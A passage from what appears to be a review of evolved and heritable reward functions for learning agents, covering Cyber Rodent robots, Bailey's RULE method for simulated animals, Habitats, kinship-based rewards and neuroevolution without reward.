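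The main robot experiment compared embodied evolution with centralized selection over 20 simulated runs. The two performed similarly, with embodied evolution ahead only at the start. This is good evidence that a central ranking was unnecessary. The experiment didn't measure the benefit of shaping, which would require a comparison with robots that evolved everything else but learned from the basic reward alone.

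The 2014 simulations provide indirect evidence. Elfwing and Doya ran 70 populations, ten at each of seven battery densities, for 1,000 generations each. They report that the speed of mating depended strongly on the evolved shaping rewards, and that each step saved per mating was associated with about one more offspring per life. A step is 0.24 seconds, and agents left roughly 16 to 20 offspring, so small improvements in learning could matter a great deal. But some of the correlation may have other causes, because the populations also differed in their mating strategies and number of batteries.

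Evolved rewards for mating also varied more in quality than those for foraging. In Doya and Taniguchi's illustration of several evolved reward functions, the labels range from 35 to 40 steps per battery but from 56 to 130 steps per mating. If each label describes a separate result of evolution, the slowest maters took more than twice as long as the fastest. This would fit Elfwing's remark that the shaping rewards for mating differed between runs and kept improving throughout evolution. Mating is harder to learn because the target moves and is also learning.

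Changes in two of the learning parameters suggest that the shaping rewards were working. The temperature, which sets how often an agent tries actions that it doesn't currently rate as best, quickly evolved to zero, so agents stopped exploring at random. The other parameter, λ, controls how strongly a reward also changes the estimates for earlier actions. With a high λ, capturing a battery gives credit to many of the movements that led up to it. In the final generation, populations that mated more had lower values of λ.

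Both changes make sense if the shaping rewards give accurate feedback immediately. Laud and DeJong define the reward horizon as the number of decisions an agent makes before it gets accurate feedback. The horizon is as long as the task when only the goal gives a reward, but a single step when the shaping potential equals the optimal value function. In the second case, the agent needs neither random exploration to find the goal nor a long memory to learn how it got there. However, an agent without random exploration depends heavily on its inherited potential. If batteries began to look different, so that the old potential steered the agent away from them, the agent might take a long time to discover the error.

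### From simulation to real robots

Elfwing and colleagues transferred the best evolved solutions to two real Cyber Rodents, which learned to forage and mate about as well as the simulated ones did under the same conditions. The companion study also found no significant difference between simulation and hardware on a foraging task. Successful transfer matters because simulated evolution can exploit errors in the simulator. Shaping rewards may be less vulnerable to such errors than a fixed policy, since the real robot still learns its own movements and can correct for differences in its wheels or camera.

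But the evolution took place in simulation. With 20 agents living for 288 seconds each, one generation takes 96 minutes on a real robot. A run of 1,000 generations would take about 67 days without a break, and all 70 runs would take nearly 13 years. In the earlier study, three real robots continued evolving for about ten generations after 40 in simulation, and their average fitness rose significantly. Those agents had already learned their basic behaviours, though, so only the choice between behaviours and the length of recharging evolved. Elfwing calls hardware validation the main unrealized goal of the thesis and attributes this partly to the difficulty of keeping real batteries charged for long enough.

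### When to eat and when to mate

At each step, a Cyber Rodent uses a small network to choose between foraging and mating, rather than comparing rewards for food and mating. The network computes a sum of five inputs, each multiplied by an inherited weight: the agent's energy, its distances to the nearest battery, tail-lamp and face, and a constant. If the sum is positive, the mating learner takes control, and otherwise the foraging learner does.

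This network produced two strategies in the 2014 simulations. When foragers saw a battery and another robot's tail, they always went for the battery. Trackers with enough energy instead waited behind the other robot until it turned round. Of the 70 populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and 9 were mixed. Four of the seven populations with the highest fitness at their battery density were mixed.

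Elfwing and Doya took one mixed population and varied the proportions. An agent's expected number of offspring is roughly its number of matings times the sum of its own energy and its partner's, with full energy counted as 1:

| Agent and company | Matings per life | Own energy + partner's energy | Expected offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager among foragers | 10 | 0.81 + 0.81 | 16.2 |
| Tracker among trackers | 13 | 0.77 + 0.77 | 20.0 |
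| Rare forager among trackers | almost 13 | 0.81 + 0.77 | about 20.5 |

These estimates are close to the measured averages of about 16 for foragers alone and 20 for trackers alone. Foragers do best when they are rare, because the trackers do the waiting. As foragers become more common, they meet fewer trackers and lose their advantage, so the population settles at about 25% foragers.

Both types get the same basic reward of 1 for a battery and 1 for a mating, but they differ in the weights that switch between behaviours. When a forager passes up a mate for a battery, it does so because of these weights, not because it values energy more. Here selection changed what the agents did to survive without changing what they found rewarding, much as innate actions took over from inherited evaluations in Ackley and Littman's world.

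### Survival as a constraint

Uchibe and Doya gave evolved rewards a larger role. In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning* (2008), the robots have fixed extrinsic rewards for capturing batteries, mating and avoiding collisions, and evolution supplies an intrinsic reward based on what the robots see. The learner does not add the two kinds together. It tries to

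maximize the average intrinsic reward, while keeping the average of each extrinsic reward at or above a threshold Gᵢ.

A later chapter, Uchibe and Doya's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, explains the algorithm. While every extrinsic reward is above its threshold, the agent changes its policy in the direction that most increases the intrinsic reward. When an extrinsic reward falls to its threshold, the algorithm removes the part of the change that would affect that reward. If the reward has fallen below the threshold, the algorithm adds a correction to raise it.

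This can lead to quite different behaviour from adding up the rewards. In one small test problem, an action gives an intrinsic reward of 2 and extrinsic rewards of 1, −1 and 0. These add up to 2, so a learner that maximizes the sum favours this action. That learner earned more intrinsic reward than the constrained learner, but it violated the threshold of zero for the second extrinsic reward. The constrained learner found the best policy that met all three thresholds.

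A simulated robot arm shows how much the thresholds matter. The arm gets an intrinsic reward for being close to any of four objects, a positive extrinsic reward for touching a square, and a negative one for touching a star. Without constraints, the arm learned to touch objects regardless of kind. With a threshold of zero, it learned to avoid the star after about 1,000 attempts but still touched the neutral circle and triangle. When Uchibe and Doya raised the threshold to 0.5, it gradually stopped touching anything but the square. The intrinsic reward was the same in all three cases, which suggests that a strict enough constraint largely determines what the learner does.

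In the hardware experiment, Uchibe and Doya put three Cyber Rodents in a 6 by 5 metre field with many batteries and four obstacles. After about 130 minutes, all three had learned to forage well enough to keep operating there. The evolved intrinsic rewards for seeing batteries and other robots encouraged the robots to approach them. But when a robot maximized its intrinsic reward without the constraints, it "just wandered".

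So the robots looked after themselves because of constraints the designers had written, not because of the evolved reward alone, although that reward was formally their aim. In both series of experiments, the designers had decided that capturing batteries was worthwhile, and selection mainly affected how quickly and in what way the robots learned to do it. Testing whether selection would make energy rewarding in the first place requires the reward for food to be heritable.

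## Rewards that change without a fixed measure of success

In the robot experiments, the designers fixed the rewards for capturing a battery and for mating. Bailey instead made such rewards heritable in a population of simulated animals. The simulation has no explicit fitness function, and each mother adjusts the reward weights she passes to her offspring according to her own experience, so the reward function can change as the world changes.

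### A world of plants, animals and coins

The animals, called Ents, live on a flat surface where plants grow and drop fruit. They eat plants, processed fruit and one another. Living and moving use energy, and an Ent starves when its reserves run out. It can live for up to 200 simulated seconds and makes 50 decisions a second. When a well-fed adult is ready to be a mother, contact with a compatible Ent produces an offspring, which starts with enough energy for about ten seconds.

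Ents can also give one another four "currencies", including processed food and coins. Bailey found no consistent trends in this trade, but the coins are central to the experiments. A batch falls every ten seconds, and Ents can pick the coins up but gain nothing from having them.

At each step, an Ent's reward is

R = θ_food × food eaten + θ_repro × offspring + θ_pain × pain + Σ θ_j × change in currency j

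Bailey set the starting weights by hand: 0.3 for food, 1 for reproduction, 0.3 for each coin and 0.1 for the other currencies. The weight for pain, which includes injuries and dying before the maximum age, stays at −1.

All Ents share one policy, a neural network that learns from the whole population at once. Its inputs include what an Ent sees and how close it is to starving, but not the Ent's reward weights. Two Ents with different weights therefore behave alike in the same situation. The weights affect behaviour only by changing what the shared network learns.

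### How a mother changes the weights

Bailey's method is called RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation. Along with its weights, an Ent inherits an expectation of how much reward it should have received from each source by a given age. When it becomes a mother, the following happens for every source i except pain:

1. The mother's rewards from that source so far add up to a total, A_i.
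2. RULE compares this total with E_i(τ), the expectation for her age group τ.
3. If the total is higher than expected, the weight and the expectation both go up by a fixed step. If it is lower, both go down.
4. The offspring inherits the new weight and the new expectation.

In symbols:

θ_i ← θ_i + β_i × sign(A_i − E_i(τ))

E_i(τ) ← E_i(τ) + α_i × sign(A_i − E_i(τ))

For coins, β is 0.0114 and α is 0.00113. Suppose a mother's expected reward from coins at her age is 0.6, or two coins at 0.3 each, but she has picked up only one. Her offspring's coin weight will be 0.3 − 0.0114 = 0.2886, and its expected reward from coins at that age will be about 0.599. About 26 such steps in a row would bring the weight down to zero.

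This rule can reinforce its own changes. If the offspring collects two coins by the same age, it receives 2 × 0.2886, or about 0.577, which is less than 0.599. It then passes on an even lower weight, although it collected as many coins as the original expectation assumed. Increases can reinforce themselves in the same way. Bailey used smaller steps after finding that the weights always ran to their upper or lower limits if β was too large. The steps for coins in this example are still large enough to cause some of this feedback.

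### Inherited experience and blind mutation

Reward weights mutate randomly in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, but in RULE the mother's experience determines the direction of each change. RULE's inheritance of rewards is therefore Lamarckian.

Random mutation could hardly have worked in Bailey's world. A mutant with no reward for coins would still collect them, because it uses the same policy as every other Ent, so it would have no advantage. RULE can work without a weight changing the behaviour of the Ent that carries it. Ents that happen to collect fewer coins have more time to eat and mate, so they tend to have more offspring, each with a slightly lower coin weight. The average weight falls, and the shared network learns to collect fewer coins. Bailey compares this to a majority vote, though only mothers vote and those with more offspring have more votes.

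Inherited experience can speed up adaptation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) points out that a population could reach the best behaviour in a single generation if its members fully learned it and passed all of it on. In *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (Eiben, 2024), simulated robots that passed on learned behaviour did better in changing environments than robots that did not.

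But a parent's experience is useful only if it still applies to the offspring. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) classifies environments by how much their demands conflict and how well agents can anticipate changes. In one of its test environments, the direction of the goal reverses every generation, so what a parent has learned could mislead its offspring unless they can sense the new direction. In Bailey's main test, by contrast, a mother's experience remains relevant because the supply of coins only ever increases.

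### Too many coins

Bailey trained the Ents until they formed stable populations and collected coins, then held this policy fixed. Populations survived with up to 30 coins every ten seconds but always died out at 50 or more, because the Ents spent too much time collecting coins.

In the main test, the supply started at 10 coins every ten seconds and rose steadily, reaching 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds. Runs lasted up to 20,000 seconds. In some runs, the genes for body size, lifespan and other physical traits could also evolve. The table shows how many populations survived and, where none did, the average time until they died out.

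| What could change | Slower increase | Faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) |
| Bodies | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) |
| Policy | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) |
| Policy and bodies | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) |
| Policy and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Policy, rewards and bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) |

All populations survived when the supply stayed at 10. As it rose, learning with fixed rewards only delayed extinction. When rewards could change but bodies could not, the average coin weight in surviving populations fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04. These Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer passed up food or mates for them.

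Bailey suggests that the Ents with fixed rewards could have earned more by collecting fewer coins and living longer, but died out before they discovered this. They were also very short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and 50 steps a second, the −1 penalty for an early death counts for only about −0.3 if the death is 2.4 seconds away. Any further away, and the penalty counts for less than a coin within reach.

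When bodies could evolve as well, every population died out if the supply rose quickly. Most survived if it rose slowly, and in Bailey's example the Ents evolved to about half their original size and had shorter lives. There were so many of them that they eventually collected nearly all the coins without endangering the population.

The comparison with fixed rewards shows that changing the rewards saved these populations, but not that the mothers' experience had to guide the changes. A better control would change the weights by steps of the same size in random directions. Such steps would probably cancel out on average and the populations would die, but Bailey did not test this.

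Results can depend heavily on the choice of random control. Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, studied simulated individuals that harvest food, divide and pass on some of their learned action preferences. With this inheritance, populations filled at least 95% of their world in all 20 runs. When offspring inherited random changes of the same overall size, no population did. But when the random changes were limited to situations in which the parent had learned something, 18 of 20 populations did. Populations that inherited what the parent had learned still reached that level faster, in 2,290 rounds on average compared with 7,160.

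Such a control would be useful for RULE partly because the coin weight began to fall at the start of the test, when the supply was still harmless. This may be because even a few coins take time to collect, but the feedback described above could also have contributed. But the growing supply should have pushed the weight up, since Ents could easily collect more coins than they had inherited an expectation of collecting, and in some lineages the weight did rise at first. The overall fall therefore suggests that differences in the number of offspring did affect the weight.

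### Vitamins, poisons and unfamiliar objects

In the next experiment, picking up a coin changed an Ent's energy and its chance of becoming ready to reproduce. Bailey called the helpful coins vitamins and the harmful ones poisons. All populations used RULE with fixed bodies, and the coin weight again started at 0.3.

| Object | Energy per object | Chance of reproducing | Increase in supply | Survived | Final coin weight | Final food weight |
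|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger vitamin | +10 | × 5 | Faster | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Weaker vitamin | +0.5 | × 1.25 | Faster | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Weaker poison | −0.5 | × 0.5 | Slower | 9 of 12 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Stronger poison | −2 | × 0.1 | Faster | 0 of 12 | – | – |

The coin weight reached its maximum of 1 after about 4,000 seconds with the stronger vitamin and 8,000 with the weaker one. Bailey reports no populations with fixed rewards for comparison, so we cannot tell whether the vitamin collectors needed RULE to survive, since they already liked collecting coins and these coins were good for them. The stronger poison also came with a faster increase in supply, so either the strength or the supply could have caused the extinctions. The direction of the changes is more informative, because the same rule and starting weight led to a strong liking for vitamins and almost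 none for poison.

The coin weight could have fallen as low as −1, but even with poison it stayed just above zero. RULE seems better at removing a liking than at creating an aversion. An Ent that collects no poison gets zero reward from it, and once the expectation is also zero, nothing pushes the weight down further.

The reward for food also fell, because the Ents came to live mostly on vitamins. If the vitamins suddenly ran out, these Ents would get little reward for eating plants until RULE raised the food weight again, and they might starve before then.

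In the last experiment, Bailey trained a population that had never encountered coins and set its coin weight to 0.001. After useless coins appeared, the weight stayed near zero for 20,000 seconds. In a separate run with vitamins, the weight began to rise clearly after about 2,000 seconds and reached 1 by about 15,000. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, since neither population started with a habit of collecting coins or much reward for it. But the reward function already included a weight for coins, and RULE can only change the weights of existing sources of reward, not add a source the designer left out. Bailey suggests adding new sources when something surprising appears, but has not tried it.

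### What the designer had already supplied

Bailey writes that the Ents learn to avoid extinction "without being explicitly encouraged to survive". This is hard to reconcile with the fixed penalty for dying early. An Ent cannot learn from its own death, but because the Ents share a policy, those still alive learn from the penalty. The Ents also start with a large reward for reproduction, so both survival and reproduction were explicitly encouraged from the beginning.

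These rewards were not enough to solve the coin problem, since the populations with fixed rewards also had them and died out. But RULE's solution was close to Bailey's original reward function without the reward for coins. In the surviving populations with fixed bodies, the food weight averaged 0.32 and the reproduction weight 0.97, compared with starting values of 0.3 and 1. Bailey had chosen those starting values by trial and error because they produced stable populations, and had added the reward for coins to create a problem.

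The high reproduction weight is also weak evidence that selection maintained it, because its step size was only 0.005. It would have taken 200 consecutive downward steps to reach zero, compared with about 26 for the coin weight. The food weight could change more easily, as its fall in the vitamin experiments shows.

The update rule is based on the assumption that whatever mothers get more of than expected should become more rewarding, but it does not specify that coins are bad or vitamins good. This works well when the activity helps mothers reproduce, but RULE could also increase the reward for something that merely accompanies reproduction. If useless coins always fell next to the best food, well-fed mothers would collect many of them, and the coin weight could rise.

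The experiments show that RULE can repair a reward function that already works and extend it to an object the designer provided for, but they don't show that it could produce a reward for food or reproduction from nothing. Bailey mentions evolving the initial reward function from scratch but chose not to.

### Habitats: a population of objectives

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, let entire reward functions appear and disappear. Language models write each one as a short computer program, and a policy learns from it. Niekum's genetic programming also produced reward programs, but scored them by a fixed fitness function. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, likewise use language models but keep the programs whose policies do best on a set task. Habitats has no such task. Each generation goes as follows:

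1. Every new reward function gets a new policy, which trains on it from scratch. Policies from earlier generations stay as they are.
2. Every policy is scored under every reward function in the population.
3. A reward function survives only if no other policy scores higher on it than its own, and its own policy also beats random actions.
4. A language model called the Planner looks at the scores, chooses parents and suggests new objectives. A second one, the Mutator, writes the programs.

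If F(i, j) is the score of policy i under reward function j, then reward function i survives when

F(i, i) ≥ F(k, i) for every policy k, and F(i, i) > F(random, i)

Bolouri and colleagues tested this in a small card world with no set goal and with three simulated machines: a cart with a pole, a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah". They compared Habitats with a version without a Planner and with one that wrote each new program without using earlier ones as parents. The first two columns below are averages over the final populations in all four worlds. Quality measures how well policies do on their own reward functions relative to the rest of the population, and diversity measures how much their scores differ across reward functions.

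| Method | Quality | Diversity | Win rate after 5,000 attempts | Win rate after 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.85 | 0.38 | 47% | 62% |
| No Planner | 0.82 | 0.22 | 48% | 53% |
| No parents | 0.75 | 0.16 | 37% | 47% |

The win rates come from testing whether the evolved policies were useful for other tasks. The researchers took 15 policies from each final card population and trained a controller to switch between them on ten new card tasks. They compared it with a policy trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 attempts, counting ties as half a win. After 10,000 attempts, the Habitats controller had a higher average score on three tasks, the same score on five and a lower score on two.

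Diversity improved most clearly, although each world had only three runs. The win rates don't account for the training needed to evolve the policies. Some of the new tasks also closely resemble objectives that Habitats had already produced, such as putting cards in ascending order, collecting three of a kind and placing two equal cards around a different one. The language models had never seen the list of tasks, but these are obvious things to do with three cards.

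When there is no fixed task, the language models strongly influence what evolves. Their instructions ask for simple and interesting objectives and tell the Planner to explore more when diversity is low. Replacing Gemini 3.5 Flash with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon raised the final diversity in the card world by 62%.

### When an objective survives but its agent would not

In Habitats, an objective survives if its policy can learn it and no other policy is better at it. The objective does not have to benefit the agent, which has no energy to maintain and no offspring to produce. In a cart-pole task, one surviving objective rewarded the cart for moving steadily with its pole hanging down, which counts as failure in the usual version of the task.

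A sensible objective can also be removed. In one card run, a policy trained on a mixture of arithmetic patterns put cards in order better than the policy trained to do that. The ordering objective was removed, along with three others that the first policy had mastered. The Planner and Mutator later filled the population with new objectives.

In Bailey's world, by contrast, how well an Ent achieves its own objective matters only if it affects how long the Ent lives or how many offspring it has. The Ents with fixed rewards were excellent coin collectors, and a reward for collecting coins could easily have survived in Habitats. But in Bailey's ecosystem, that reward led all their populations to extinction as the supply of coins grew.

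## Rewarding gene survival directly, or using no reward at all

A designer could try to prevent extinctions like those in Bailey's world by rewarding the survival of an agent's genes directly, which would leave no proxy to go wrong. Researchers have tried this, and they have also tried using no reward and letting births and deaths select the agents' behaviour.

### Counting living copies of a gene

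Abrantes and colleagues wanted agents to pursue fitness through learning alone, without an outer loop that searches for a reward function. Selection favours genes that survive and spread, whichever bodies carry them, so the researchers rewarded each agent for every living copy of its genes.

Each agent has a list of N genes. The kinship k(i, j) of two agents is the share of the N positions at which their genes match. At every step, a living agent i receives the sum of its kinship with all living agents, itself included:

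K(t) = sum of k(i, j) over all agents j alive at time t

An agent has a kinship of 1 with itself, so it adds 1 to its own reward at each step that it is alive. An identical relative also adds 1, and an agent that shares half its genes adds 0.5.

If the rewards stopped at death, an agent would have no reason to leave its family in a good position. The last reward therefore covers everything that happens afterwards. If T is the first step at which the agent is dead, then

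final reward = K(T) + γK(T + 1) + γ²K(T + 2) + …

With this addition, the agent's return from step t is always

K(t + 1) + γK(t + 2) + γ²K(t + 3) + …

whether it is alive for the whole sum or only for part of it. Dying costs the agent 1 per step, plus whatever it would still have done for its relatives. Unlike Ackley and Littman's evaluation network, this reward function does give more for another step of life with everything else equal. But it gives just as much for another step in the life of an identical relative.

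Suppose there are three agents with five genes each:

- A has 1 1 1 1 1;
- B has 1 1 1 0 0;
- C has 0 0 1 1 1.

A has a kinship of 0.6 with both B and C, while B and C have a kinship of 0.2 with each other. A predator is about to kill two of them, and the third can save them by dying in their place. For simplicity, nobody is born and the survivors live forever. With γ at 0.9, a constant reward of 1 per step is then worth 10.

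| Agent that can save the others | Return if it lives on alone | Return if it dies for them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 12 |
| B | 10 | 10 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 8 |
| C | 10 | 10 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 8 |

A should sacrifice itself, and B and C should not. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made the same calculation when he joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins.

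A simulator can compute the final reward by continuing to run the world after the agent's death. With γ at 0.9 and room for 100 agents, 88 more steps are enough to get within 0.1 of the true value. To avoid these extra steps, Abrantes and colleagues estimate the final reward as the average of the surviving relatives' value functions, weighted by kinship. This is exact for identical relatives, who expect the same return as the dead agent would have. For distant relatives, it seems to overestimate the reward. If B died and left A and C, each would expect a return of 16, so the estimate would be 16, twice the true value of 8. B would then learn to sacrifice itself when it should not.

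### From family violence to self-sacrifice

The main world is a 50 by 50 grid with five founders. Each has a single, unique gene that only marks its family. An agent needs one unit of food per step and dies of old age after 50 steps. Between the ages of 5 and 40, it can have an identical child once it has stored more than 20 units, and it gives 10 of them to the child. It can also attack its neighbours. Two hits kill, and the attacker gets half of the victim's food. There are no mutations. Each family has its own neural network, which controls all its members and learns from them.

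Abrantes and colleagues describe four eras of learning. Agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. They then gathered enough food to reproduce, and because they met relatives more often, violence within families peaked. Next, they learned to spare relatives, and average lifespan reached its maximum. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives kill and eat them. Lives became shorter, but the population grew.

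To check whether this cannibalism helped, the researchers blocked attacks within one family, and that family became smaller. The same test before the fourth era had the opposite result. So agents rewarded directly for their genes' survival learned to give up their lives when their food was worth more to a younger relative.

The researchers also compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that samples many sets of network weights and moves towards those with higher fitness. The learning agents had larger populations, longer lives and more births. When the two best families from each method shared a world, those from CMA-ES soon died out. The learning agents clearly won, but CMA-ES was not designed for worlds in which the other agents keep changing, as Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge. CMA-ES also searched for policies rather than reward functions, so the comparison doesn't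 show whether rewarding gene survival works better than an evolved reward for food. It may not, since the bird in the worm experiment did terribly when rewarded for fitness itself.

Abrantes and colleagues used a proxy themselves. Their "sugary" reward replaces each living relative with the food that relative has just collected, again weighted by kinship. A family that forages badly takes a while to starve, so bad behaviour reduces the food collected well before it reduces the number of living relatives. The four eras appeared most clearly with the sugary reward. They also appeared with the original reward, but less smoothly, and some families fell behind for a time.

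They also used the sugary reward in a harder world, where agents have 32 genes and a child gets half of them from each parent. The agents learned to meet in one part of the map when they were fertile, and the founders' genes survived better as training went on. Since the reward was for food, this result gives little evidence about whether agents can learn from gene survival directly when most relatives share only some of their genes.

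### Longevity, replication or both

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, propose three rewards based on the same measure of kinship:

- the longevity reward adds up the agent's kinship with each different genotype alive, however many copies there are;
- the replication reward adds the kinship of every newborn and subtracts the kinship of every agent that dies;
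- the combined reward adds up the agent's kinship with every living agent, which is Abrantes and colleagues' K(t).

The table follows agents A, B and C through three events and gives the rewards for an agent with A's genes.

| Event | Alive afterwards | Longevity | Replication | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| A has an identical child | A, A, B, C | 2.2 | 1 | 3.2 |
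| B dies | A, A, C | 1.6 | −0.6 | 2.6 |
| The older A dies | A, C | 1.6 | −1 | 1.6 |

The longevity reward can lead to different choices from the other two. Suppose A must choose between having a child and saving B. Under the longevity reward, saving B prevents a loss of 0.6 per step, while a child adds nothing straight away, though a spare copy makes the genotype less likely to disappear. Under the combined reward, the child is worth 1 per step and B only 0.6, so A should have the child.

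The replication and combined rewards differ less than they seem to. The replication reward is the change in K, so its discounted sum is

[K(1) − K(0)] + γ[K(2) − K(1)] + … = (1 − γ)[K(1) + γK(2) + …] − K(0)

The last bracket is the return under the combined reward, and K(0) is fixed before the agent acts. The same policy is therefore best under both rewards if the sums continue after death. If they stop at death, only the combined reward gives the agent credit for each further step it survives.

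So far Rosseau and colleagues have results only for prisoner's dilemmas, in which an agent that cooperates loses c and gives its partner b. They add the partner's payoff, multiplied by the kinship h, to the agent's own reward. Cooperating should then increase an agent's total reward when hb > c, which is Hamilton's rule, the biologist W. D. Hamilton's condition for altruism to spread. In a network of 64 Q-learners that could recognise one another, agents learned to cooperate when h was above roughly c/b. In another network, where agents could not recognise their partners, they cooperated more when most of their partners came from their own genetic community.

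These experiments show that Q-learners can learn from a reward that includes their relatives' payoffs. They do not test survival, since no agent is born or dies and the discount factor is zero. An earlier version of the work, *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*, included two such network games. Tests of the three survival rewards are still only planned. They would use Neural MMO, a game world where agents need food and water and can fight.

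### What an animal would have to know

To compute any of these rewards, a simulator has to check the genes of every living agent, however far away. An animal or a robot can at best recognise some of the relatives around it. Abrantes and colleagues call their reward "given by God, and therefore, only possible within a simulation". Their agents also observe the kinship of every neighbour in view, the size of their family and the total population, so they know far more about their relatives than most animals could.

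Even with a perfect count of its descendants, an agent has to work out which of its actions changed the count. If a parent leaves food for its child, the benefit may be a grandchild many steps later, and by then other agents' actions will have affected the count too. Discounting limits this problem by making the agent short-sighted. At a discount factor of 0.9, a descendant alive 50 steps from now, one full lifespan in this world, adds only about 0.005 to today's return. The agent could therefore neglect its great-grandchildren even though its reward function counts them in full.

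The final reward also comes too late to help the agent that earned it. It helps in the simulation because the family's network outlives each member and learns from 400 copies of the world at once, much as Bailey's Ents learned from one another's early deaths. An animal would need a reward for something it can sense while alive.

A simple reward for staying alive is easier to learn from, as long as the learner can try again. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such a reward on a learner controlling a simulated body moved by muscles. Trained only to keep going, the learner lasted 935 steps on average. An otherwise identical learner trained with the usual task reward lasted 922, a difference within the variation between runs. The task reward was 1 per step minus penalties, so it already rewarded survival. Rewarding survival alone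 led to more muscle effort. Both learners could fail and restart many times during training.

### Behaviour that evolves without reward

Evolution can also select policies directly. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, simulated up to 2,500 agents that neither receive rewards nor learn. A neural network with fixed weights controls each agent, and a child inherits its parent's weights with small random changes.

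Whether an agent survives and can reproduce depends only on its energy. Newborns have 65 units, every step uses 0.1, and every action except idling uses 1 more. A plant gives 20 units. An agent with at least 85 units can use 30 to have a child, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can also give 20 units to a neighbour in front of them. Giving doesn't help the giver to survive or reproduce, so the behaviour should disappear unless it helps copies of the giver's genes.

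The researchers made life harder for infants (agents younger than 100 steps) by reducing the energy they got from plants or by making their attempts to eat or move fail more often. They ran each setting 20 times, for 500,000 steps per run. In settings where being fed added more to an infant's lifespan, agents fed others more. They also directed more of that feeding at their own offspring, even after the researchers accounted for how often parents happened to be facing their offspring.

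The benefit of being fed explained about 25% of the variation in the logarithm of feeding and 12% of the variation in the logarithm of its selectivity. These figures are hard to interpret, because the researchers measured the benefit by comparing the lifespans of infants that were and were not fed. An infant that dies at once has little chance of being fed, so fed infants would tend to live longer even if the food did nothing. The effect of making infancy harder is more convincing, because the researchers controlled the difficulty themselves.

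Agents could see which infants were their own. When they couldn't, the link between benefit and feeding weakened, and it weakened further when newborns appeared at random places instead of beside their parents. Much of the care seems to have depended on agents feeding whoever was nearby, often a relative. Agents thus evolved to care for offspring at a disadvantage to themselves, without any count of relatives or reward for feeding offspring.

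In an earlier study, *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated robots evolved over hundreds of generations, and Hamilton's rule correctly predicted how closely related they had to be for altruism to evolve. The experimenters set the costs and benefits of helping themselves, whereas in the study by Taylor-Davies and colleagues these follow from energy, births and deaths.

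Agents can adapt during their lives without reward if their networks have a memory. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) evolved such agents in a world where plants spread from other plants. When they tested 50 of the agents, each alone, 9 ate less readily where food was plentiful, leaving plants that could spread. They ate more when other agents appeared. But three of the five populations collapsed after growing too fast.

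Selection without reward seems to need large populations. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, ran worlds with up to 60,000 agents. In one world, agents live in the sea and wander onto a beach, where many die of thirst and leave behind material that others need to reproduce. Agents with a compass evolved to collect this material and return to the water. They did so in every run on grids of 256 by 256 or larger, but less reliably on smaller grids, where populations more often died out first. In one typical run without a compass, the sea gradually emptied and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. No agent there could learn the way back during its life, so the population depended on a useful mutation appearing before it died out.

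Ge and Cheng (2026) directly compared evolution with reward learning in *Neuroevolution Arena* and got mixed results. They trained three kinds of population in a world with births, deaths and fights. Two kinds also learned from handmade rewards for events such as reproducing and winning fights. They then stopped all learning and mutation and let saved networks compete for space. The lifetimes and population sizes below are for small networks.

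| Population | Average lifetime (steps) | Population size | Contests won by small networks | Contests won by wide networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution only | 29.1 | 6,008 | 11 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Evolution in the first layer, reward learning in the others | 67.1 | 5,071 | 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Reward learning in all layers | 62.8 | 4,905 | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Reward learners lived more than twice as long, but there were fewer of them, and those with small networks won fewer contests. Longer individual lives therefore don't necessarily make a lineage more successful. The contest ranking is uncertain, because each kind of agent had only three training runs and just 4 of the 15 pairings had the same winner in all three. The populations also differed in how offspring inherited their networks.

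### Learning that stops using reward

Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) asked in *Breaching the Bottleneck* whether evolution could begin with learning from reward and then replace it. In their task, an agent has ten steps to reach a target. It gets a reward only at the end, and the reward is larger the closer it has come to the target. The agent sees where the target is, but its view is rotated by an angle that changes from one life to the next, so in each life it has 50 attempts to learn how its movements relate to what it sees.

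The agent's own movements reveal the angle much faster than the reward does. If the agent moves east and the target shifts downwards in its view instead of to the left, the view must be rotated by a quarter turn. An agent that could make this inference would know the angle after a single step, without any reward.

Arnold and colleagues gave evolution two ways to change an agent's network during its life. One is ordinary reinforcement learning. The other is neuromodulation, in which signals inside the network change its connections. These signals can depend on what the agent sees and does, but not on the reward. In a typical run, the change happened as follows:

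1. Learning from reward appeared in generation 3.
2. Neuromodulation began to help in generation 5.
3. From about generation 10, agents could learn something by neuromodulation alone.
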